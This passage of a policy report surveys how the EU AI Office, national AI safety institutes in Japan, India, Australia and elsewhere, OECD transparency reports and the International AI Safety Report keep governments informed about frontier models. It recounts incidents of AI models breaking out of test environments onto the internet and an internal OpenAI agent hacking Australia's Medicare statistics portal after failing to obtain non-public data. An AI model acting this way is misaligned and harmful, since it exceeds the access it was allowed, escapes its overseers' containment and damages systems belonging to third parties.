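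National governments in the EU don't automatically see everything that providers report. Incident reports go to national authorities "as appropriate", while Model Reports go to the Office, so Germany's cybersecurity agency may know less about a new American model than a few dozen officials in Brussels. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify. A country such as Japan would first have to negotiate an arrangement and find a suitable authority to receive the information.

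### Does the Act cover models that are still inside the company?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their incidents fall outside the AI Office's authority because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his comments.

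The Commission has two answers, one of which is based on effects. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The other answer is that the duties apply throughout a model's life. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Parts of the preamble support this view. Recital 115 covers serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But Recital 97 also excludes models that a company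 uses only for research and development before they reach the market, so both sides can cite it.

Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Commission would find it hard to apply to a breakout. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

Scholars also disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

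The Commission's case looks strongest when the model was already on sale in the EU or went on sale there later. The provider of such a model has to show that it assessed the risks properly, and a break-in during testing is obvious evidence about those risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the possible charge as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case is much weaker if the company has never offered the model in the EU. Anthropic's three break-ins involved an unreleased internal model as well as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so the Office could conceivably have a right to answers about some of the break-ins but not others.

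A model that an American company uses only internally, to write code or run experiments, is even harder for the Office to reach. Because the model has no European customers and the company may never plan to sell it, the company could argue that it owes no notice under Article 52, however much computing power the training took. The Office could learn about the model later, from the Model Report of a successor that the model helped to build, or after the model had caused damage in Europe. On the official's reading, the Act gives the Office little right to ask about such models before something goes wrong.

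The powers to restrict or recall a model don't help much either. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that providers can say they have shut down a model and are using a different one. If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies could challenge its interpretation in the EU's courts, which might take years to settle the matter.

### Staff and testing capacity

The Office has few people for this work. After the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos led to questions about whether the EU could enforce its own rules, Agence Europe reported that the Office employed more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Fortune reported a few days later that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even with them, the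 Office would have a small staff to read every large provider's frameworks, Model Reports, incident reports and replies, and to test models.

The AI Office can draw on outside experts. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. Euronews reported that the experts were worried that many incidents may go unreported. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

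The EU is still planning most of its own testing capacity. In July the European Commission (2026) announced that it would help set up an EU evaluation capacity to support the Office and work with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised a secure platform for testing the cyber abilities of AI by the end of 2026. Its stated purpose is to find out how critical sectors such as energy and health can use models safely, which is different from checking a developer's claims about risk. ENISA got access to Mythos through an invitation from Anthropic, not through the Act.

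There is no public sign that the Office has used Article 92 to test a model. Until it does, it must rely mostly on what the companies write. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

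## How do Japan, India and other governments keep informed?

AISI gets American models early because developers find its tests useful, and the EU AI Office can fine a developer that ignores its questions. Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia have much less of either advantage. France is covered by the EU's law, but the AI Office in Brussels holds the powers over developers. All seven countries have a public institute for AI safety, and at least three have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the published summaries, these agreements more often offer talks about test methods than access to models for testing. There is no public sign that any of the seven has on its own tested an American model before release.

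### Seven institutes

Information about most of these bodies is scarce. "Not established" in the table leaves open whether the thing exists.

| Country | Public body | Staff and budget | Agreements with American developers | Own test of an American model before release | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff; extra budgets of ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion | Anthropic (October 2025), OpenAI (May 2026) | None by April 2026 | Guides, an open-source test tool, joint tests |
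| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Not established | Company commitments at the summit of February 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Not established | OpenAI and Anthropic (both June 2026) | Not established | Joint tests |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Not established | Not established | Not established | Joint tests, including the pilot of 2024 |
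| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Not established | Not established | Not established | Joint tests |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Anthropic (about 1 April 2026) | Not established | Joint tests, before the institute opened |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Not established | Not established | Not established | Joint tests |

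The international network of institutes runs the joint tests, and all of these countries except India belong to it. Some members also work in pairs. Akinai (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* that thirty people from Japan and South Korea held a first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, where the Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle more than text. Such exchanges improve a country's tests but don't give it access to unreleased models.

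### Japan's institute and its two agreements

Japan founded its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, three months after the UK. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at the UK's AISI. J-AISI sits inside a government IT agency, and twelve ministries and agencies take part in it, according to its structural overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

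On 7 April 2026, Japanese officials presented the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI. It concluded that the institute had lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. A week earlier, J-AISI had listed an open-source tool for safety tests among its achievements. According to the plan, NEC and other contractors built that tool and J-AISI published it under its own name. J-AISI also wasn't checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions, which a security agency would want to know about.

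Money is now less of a problem. The ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, a little under half of what AISI started with. But it has to cover tests of Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents and research on robot safety. The funding for pre-release testing of frontier models goes to a study that should lead to a dedicated test facility.

Hiring looks harder, and J-AISI complains that civil service pay rules make it difficult to recruit specialists. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. Under the draft plan's roadmap, it would have 60 in the first year and 100 within three. J-AISI also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose partner bodies follow different rules on handling information. That could deter a developer from handing over an unreleased model, since it would want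 to know exactly who could see the model. The Cabinet Office intends to use Japan's security clearance system to tighten the handling of information.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signed its first agreement with an American developer, Anthropic, on 29 October 2025. J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes it as an agreement to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of their models, and to keep exchanging views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary also lists developing tools and benchmarks. The exchange of views could be valuable if it covers Anthropic's own forecasts, but Anthropic decides how much to reveal.

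The agreement with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026. In its summary, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute says the two sides agree to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and to exchange views on safety in particular industries. Neither summary mentions access to models, before or after release.

Japan's Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to test the new products of companies that have signed agreements, starting with whether people could misuse them. In December 2025, the governing party's digital committee went further, proposing that developers around the world should commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before launch. Both ideas need the companies to agree to terms that the published summaries of the agreements don't contain. AISI persuaded companies partly by finding weaknesses they could fix, and J-AISI would probably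 have to show that it can do the same.

The Japanese government has had access to at least one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government and some banks had gained access by early June 2026 to strengthen their own defences rather than to assess the model.

### What Japan's AI law lets the state ask for

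Japan passed an AI law in 2025. Three of its articles matter here, in the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025):

- Article 7: businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
- Article 16: the state collects information on AI trends at home and abroad, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and gives guidance and advice based on what it finds.
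- Article 25: the government's AI headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, may request materials and explanations from public bodies. From anyone else, including companies, it may "ask for necessary cooperation" if it finds this particularly necessary.

If the headquarters asked OpenAI for its internal test results on a new model, it could cite the duty to cooperate in Article 7. The law sets no fine for refusing, and it gives the state no right to test the model or question staff. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* interprets Article 16 as allowing the government to issue guidance to a company that breaches its obligations, and possibly to disclose the matter publicly. A company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries might take the threat of publicity seriously, but it is a much weaker threat than a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

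The law's reach abroad is less of an issue. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the government's guidelines under the law include overseas companies among the "AI business operators" they address, though the guidelines are meant to promote voluntary action.

Japan may yet ask for more information. In mid-2026 the government drafted a revised national AI plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*. Under the draft, the government would use its Article 16 inquiries more nimbly and keep the AI law under constant review, because highly capable models are making the risks more complex and serious. The draft also calls on J-AISI to evaluate such models "actively" where they could threaten national security. It doesn't propose penalties or a duty to report incidents.

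### India: a summit and a large market

India hosted the fourth international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. TIME described hundreds of thousands of visitors and recalled that the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI. But according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), safety was not a core theme in New Delhi, and Indian officials tried to present a broader view of what governing AI could mean.

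The main thing India obtained from the developers was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the companies, along with Canada's Cohere and four Indian developers. The commitments are voluntary, and there are two of them:

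1. The companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings. Fortune (2026) reported that these should help policymakers and researchers understand AI's effects, and DGA Group mentions jobs and skills in particular.
2. The companies will improve how they evaluate their systems across languages and cultures.

Usage data would help an Indian ministry find out whether software firms in Bengaluru are replacing junior programmers, but not what the next model will be able to do. The first commitment probably changed little for Anthropic, since the company already published its Economic Index. The second commitment is more relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tamil, and a developer that tests only in English won't find out. But neither commitment, as described, gives India early access to a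 model, incident reports or anything else that isn't also available to other governments.

India's bargaining power comes from the number of people there who use American models or might soon pay for them. Officials could make government contracts conditional on test results. They could also offer the companies something they lack, such as expert testing in Indian languages, in return for early access, which would resemble AISI's approach. Or they could threaten to restrict a product, but that threat isn't very credible while Indian companies and students depend on the product and the government has presented itself as a champion of wider use.

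The EU's long wait for Mythos 5 also suggests that a big market is not enough to secure access. India would need either a law like the EU's or testers whom the companies want to work with. It is unclear how many people India's institute employs or whether it has tested any frontier model. The international network of institutes met in New Delhi during the summit, but India was still not on the member list J-AISI published in July.

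The summit was more useful as a meeting place. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, there, and the ministry and the company signed a memorandum in June, Digital Today reported. It covers AI's effect on cyber attack and defence, the misuse of models in Korean, and red-team tests of autonomous agents. That month the Korean institute also signed a memorandum with OpenAI on test methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, according to Digital Today. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) adds that the two will exchange technical information for a safety assessment suited to the Korean language and society. South Korea, which did not host the summit, thus obtained more specific promises than the summit's general commitments contain.

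### The Medicare breach

Australia looked fairly well prepared in the spring of 2026. It had a new AI safety institute with a budget of A$29.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*. It also had a memorandum with Anthropic, under which the company would share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). On paper, this was more than Japan got. An agent belonging to OpenAI, not Anthropic, then broke into a government website.

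In November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the news spread. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacks the Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
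| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | OpenAI; the email goes unnoticed that day |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | The cybersecurity team at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 14–15 September | The team investigates and confirms the flaw | Technology executives at the agency |
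| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute |

By 24 September the public also knew about the hack. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Hollingworth also reports that three other government systems might be affected. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes Albanese as saying that the disclosure took "way too long".

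The damage seems to have been limited. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. For the first three months, though, only OpenAI could judge how serious the breach was.

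Of the 92 days or so between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident. A reporting duty would not have helped much with those, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A duty to monitor agents closely might have. (The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so there was a good reason to watch it.)

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send an email, and a legal deadline could have made the clearest difference at this stage. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the incident had counted as serious, that deadline would have fallen on 17 August at the latest. But OpenAI has also failed to file a report that EU law required, so a deadline would have improved Australia's chances of hearing sooner without guaranteeing it.

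The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI sent its report to an address meant for tips from the public, and Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw and several more to alert the centre of government. A named official for developers to call would have shortened the delay, even without a new law. The institute that was supposed to follow frontier AI for the government was among the last to hear. Its agreement with Anthropic did not help because the agent was OpenAI's.

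The Australian government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Before the breach came to light, the member of parliament Kate Chaney had argued for spending up to A$100 million a year on the country's AI Safety Institute (QOSHE, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, 2026). More testers would help Australia understand the models on the market, but they could not have told it about an internal agent that only OpenAI could observe.

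### Local offices and country programmes

A government with no legal claim on a developer can still try to have the developer's staff nearby. Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office in Tokyo in October 2025, and its South Korean office the day before it signed the memorandum with the science ministry. Local staff can brief officials in their own language, find the right engineer at headquarters and pass on a warning. If Services Australia and OpenAI had each known whom to call at the other, the September email might not have sat in a public inbox.

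Critics could object that these offices exist to sell. In the week of the Tokyo opening, Amodei met Takaichi and customers, addressed members of the governing party's digital committee and signed the agreement with J-AISI. Anthropic quoted him calling Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". According to the Cabinet Office, Takaichi thanked the company for working with J-AISI, cooperating on government use of AI and supporting start-ups, and said she hoped for more investment. At about the same time, Anthropic announced a national education pilot in Iceland. *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement* (Werner, 2025) reported the pilot together with the Japanese agreement. A pilot in schools gives a ministry experience of a product, and it gives the company users and a good reputation with the government.

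Information from a company with a commercial motive can be accurate but selective. The company has some reason not to mislead a government it hopes to keep as a customer, and officials who use a model every day learn things about it that no briefing covers. But its sales team will readily demonstrate what the model does well, and may know nothing about failed safety tests or models still in training. Officials hoping for investment may also not press the company very hard.

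Most of what Japan has learned through its relationship with Anthropic is private, but the April plan shows some of it. One page is headed as a threat intelligence briefing from Anthropic and describes attackers who used the company's Claude models. In one case, a group backed by the Chinese state ran a spying campaign in which AI did most of the work and humans did only 10–20%. This is useful to a committee planning cyber defences, but the page's source is a report on Anthropic's public website, which any government could have read, whether or not Anthropic had an office in its country.

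### Countries with no institute

Most countries have no public body that follows frontier AI full-time. They can read system cards and the findings of other countries' institutes, and some get training. J-AISI teaches on courses run by Japan's development agency and by a cybersecurity centre for Southeast Asia, and it has exchanged views with officials from Malaysia and Malta. The Cabinet Office wants to extend the network of institutes to Southeast Asia, Central Asia and poorer countries elsewhere. This help is mainly about how to test and govern AI, so it doesn't give these countries early news of particular models. If an American company's AI agent broke into a ministry's computer systems in one of these countries, the company would first have to work out whom to tell.

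## What do company reports to the OECD reveal?

A government with no testers, no AI law and no agreement with a developer can still read what developers write for the OECD, an intergovernmental policy forum. Since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several dozen other organisations have filled in its questionnaire on how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 answers contain some useful detail about how the companies are run, but add very little to what the companies had already published about their models. The OECD doesn't ask which models are coming next.

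### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, the G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code, one of the founding documents collected in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, lists 11 voluntary actions, including assessing risks before release, publishing what systems can and can't do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting against insider threats.

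The code came with no way to check whether anyone followed it. In March 2024 the G7 promised to develop one with the OECD's help. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, the OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. First-round reports were due on 15 April, the date on OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, and the OECD had published 19 reports by early May.

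### The 39 questions

The wording is in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It has seven sections:

| Section | Questions | What the OECD asks about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | Types of risk, testing before release, outside experts, incident reports |
| 2. Managing risks and security | 8 | Secure testing, data quality, privacy, protection of model weights, insider threats |
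| 3. Transparency | 5 | Published test results, training data, sharing of results with governments and others |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | Who is responsible for risk, staff training, records and disclosure of incidents |
| 5. Labelling AI content | 2 | Notices to users, watermarks |
| 6. Research on safety | 4 | Spending and research on safety and on risks to society |
| 7. Benefits to society | 4 | Education, environmental and development projects |

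Most questions are open-ended, and a company can answer in a line or a page. One in the second section reads: "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" OpenAI replied in April 2025 that it used secure environments for certain tests, including tests of unreleased models, and listed restricted access, audit logs and monitoring among the protections. In the summer of 2026, its models broke out of test environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The answer may well have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it more than a year earlier, but a government could not have judged from it how well the protections worked.

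### One question, two answers

The third question in the first section is about how a company tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it in five paragraphs. OpenAI says that both people and automated systems attack its models to find weaknesses, and that it draws on a network of outside specialists. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access for several months to versions from different stages of training. OpenAI also mentions its work with the American and British institutes and with two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo.

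In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers the same question with one sentence that refers the reader to a section of its online Transparency Hub.

Neither answer tells a government much that it could not have read elsewhere. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for a detailed description of those tests, and to the o1 system card for METR's and Apollo's findings. Anthropic's report mostly refers readers to its website. That avoids duplication, and the website may be more up to date than any annual report. But a company can rewrite its web pages at any time, so an official who follows the link a year later can't be sure of reading what Anthropic was telling governments in April 2025.

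The reports are more informative where the OECD asks about the whole company, since a system card mainly covers one model. OpenAI reported that it has a dedicated insider-threat team, that outside auditors review its security at least once a year, and that it investigates the root causes of significant incidents. Anthropic reported that it had signed an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. A foreign government learns from this that competing developers have a channel for telling each other about new capabilities, but not what they share through it.

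OpenAI also wrote that it had entered into voluntary agreements with both the American and the British institutes in August 2024. The British government published its memorandum with OpenAI only in July 2025. Officials elsewhere who were hoping for a similar arrangement might have found this worth following up. (OpenAI may have been speaking loosely, because the American agreement of that month named the British institute as a partner.)

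### Who reports, and how often

The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 as of late November. The main American developers and Mistral have a mixed record. The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | First report | Pages | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 30 | Yes |
| Anthropic | April 2025 | 10 | Yes |
| Google | April 2025 | 28 | Apparently |
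| Microsoft | April 2025 | 60 | Yes |
| Amazon | October 2025 | 23 | None by late November |
| Meta | None | – | None by late November |
| xAI | None | – | None by late November |
| Mistral AI | None | – | Pledged in May, none by late November |

Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so governments that rely on voluntary disclosure will learn the least about Meta. No Chinese developer has submitted a report to the OECD.

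The other participants vary widely. Ten of the 35 reports in 2026 are from France, which held the G7 presidency that year, and eight are from Japan. Participants include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has reported in both years. The questions have to make sense to a school and a metro operator as well as to OpenAI, so they are bound to be fairly general.

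The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least every 12 months and allows the OECD to remove those that don't from its page of participants. OpenAI's and Anthropic's second reports, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026, came more than 17 months after their first. The companies may have been waiting for a revised form, which came out in May. Even so, that is a long gap in an industry where Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days. Anthropic's new report is labelled as being for the second quarter of 2026, so it probably describes the company's practices before it discovered its models' three break-ins in July.

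### The form of 2026

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. Anthropic was not on the published list but has reported anyway. The new version lets model developers, application developers and ordinary users of AI focus on the questions for their own role, and it replaces many of the open questions with tick boxes.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes several additions that would interest a government that follows frontier AI. Companies have to explain at what point they consider a severe risk unreasonable, who can approve a model's release, and what evidence the approver needs. There are also new questions about AI agents, such as whether staff can interrupt one mid-task.

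Other questions follow up on the promises that developers made in New Delhi in February 2026. The OECD asks whether a company publishes statistics on how people use its models, and whether it works with local partners to test them in under-represented languages. India obtained those promises without any means of enforcing them, but it can now see which companies claim to have kept them. Meta made the promises too, but has not filled in the form.

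The tick boxes make answers easier to compare, but they can also hide important details. The OECD now asks, "Are any national AI safety / security institutes of the AISI network involved?" A company can answer yes without specifying which institute, which model or how long the testers had, so officials in Seoul or Ottawa would learn only that some institute had taken part. Another box is for isolating test networks from external access. A setup error let Anthropic's models onto the internet during tests, but before July the company could have ticked that box in good faith.

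### What the OECD made of the first reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first reports for the OECD in September 2025. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results, including these:

- Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.
- Large technology companies pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.
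- Companies with many consumers publish system cards or similar reports, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts.
- Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few apart from some larger firms use technical tools such as watermarks.
- A small number are looking into security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

These findings describe the industry as a whole, and the summary mostly uses "many" or "most" instead of giving the number of organisations, so a ministry can't use it to find out which developer has the weakest safeguards. A government that isn't a customer also won't see what a supplier discloses in its contracts.

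Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports received by late November 2025, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI, six wrote mainly as deployers, and ten took a mixed or different approach. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other sources.

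### How much are unverified answers worth?

The OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true. It can ask for supporting information that stays out of the public report, and it can remove a participant that acts against its own answers. But removal only means losing a listing on a web page, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports were still listed after the incidents of the summer.

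The ban on confidential material probably limits the reports even more. The OECD tells companies to leave out anything confidential, proprietary or sensitive, because it publishes every answer. Even an honest developer therefore can't use the form to warn governments about a dangerous capability that it wants to keep confidential. The EU's AI Office can receive such a warning in a confidential Model Report, but most governments have no equivalent.

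Another obstacle to comparing the reports is that the companies strongly object to any ranking, according to the OECD. They argue that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, because as long as nobody verifies the answers, a ranking would reward whoever makes the most impressive claims. But without one, each government has to compare the reports itself, and those with the fewest experts are least able to.

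The largest gap in the reports is information about unreleased models. The OECD asks companies how they test models before release, but not which models they have kept back or what those models can do. It estimates that its form takes about three to four hours to complete. Anthropic has voluntarily published more than the OECD asks for. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company had revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5 in a 186-page risk report, one of a series it issues every three to six months. Any government could read about that model weeks before the OECD published Anthropic's second set of answers.

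Supporters of the framework have a more modest purpose. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued in an OECD press release (2025) that voluntary reporting provides "common reference points", which can spread good practice and make regulation less fragmented. Countries without other channels have the most to gain. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries in the group that supports the Hiroshima process, and most of them have no institute in the international network. An official in one of these countries can read four large American developers' answers to the same question in an afternoon. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the official can quote it back to the company, which is harder to do with a remark from a private meeting.

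That argument works well for some decisions. A tax authority considering an American model would want to know whether the supplier has outside security audits, how it records incidents and where to report a fault, and the reports cover all of this. The argument is much weaker for frontier information. Bogen and colleagues think the framework is valuable, but they expect it to help other AI companies, business customers and researchers first, and policymakers "eventually".

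Japan started the process, and its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a guide for organisations preparing their own reports. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026) goes through the first-round answers section by section and picks out common features and best practices. The ministry is using the American answers to improve what other companies do and disclose, and leaves it to other parts of the Japanese state to find out what American models can do.

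The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. This will be its first chance to compare two sets of answers from the same developers, although the questions have changed.

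## Can the International AI Safety Report replace direct access?

The *International AI Safety Report* can't replace access to the models, because it relies on published evidence, much of which comes from the developers, and a full edition has appeared only about once a year. For a ministry without testers, though, it is probably the best single text on what the most capable models can do, what risks they carry and how well the available safeguards work. Independent scientists write these assessments, whereas the OECD publishes companies' own answers. Anyone can download the report.

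### How the report is made

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the second edition, and its secretariat is housed in AISI.

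A team of more than 30 people wrote that edition, led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a group of senior scientists, reviewers from civil society and industry, and an advisory panel nominated by governments. The writers used evidence published before December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 220 pages and 1,451 references.

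OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the 18 industry reviewers, so they read and commented on a draft before most of the world's ministries could see it. This was a sensible way to catch mistakes. It also gave the companies a chance to argue for gentler wording, but the writers didn't have to accept any comment.

Each of the 29 countries on the report's panel nominated one representative, and some chose researchers. Germany's is Antonio Krüger, who runs DFKI, the research centre that issued *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, and Australia's is Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The panel gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer warns that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments did not negotiate the wording, so ministers could not remove awkward findings, but they don't have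 to stand by the findings either.

The International AI Safety Report is still worded cautiously, so that it holds for a field that disagrees about a lot. Its main lists of what AI can and can't do begin with "Most experts agree". It treats a plateau in capabilities, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. That range may well reflect the real uncertainty, but it is too wide for a finance ministry to plan much around.

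### Two editions, two updates and one missing country

*International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first edition, came out in January 2025, and two shorter "Key Updates" followed that autumn. Bengio (2025) introduced the October update, on capabilities, by acknowledging that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The November update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

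The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi. It is narrower than the first, omitting bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks at the frontier. It still seems to be the latest edition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) cites it alongside a newer report from the United Nations.

The experts behind the first edition came from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated panel members. The nominating countries include China, India, Japan, France, the UK, Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines, but not the United States.

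The first edition named the US Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version, and the department gave no reason. The officials may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

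The US government's refusal to back the second edition had little effect on what foreign readers could learn from it. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped to write it, and the American developers reviewed it. The report used only published evidence, so it would have left out the US government's unpublished test results in any case. The refusal mainly made the report somewhat less authoritative. Washington and Beijing had both backed the first edition, and a government could point to that when citing it to an American official as a neutral text.

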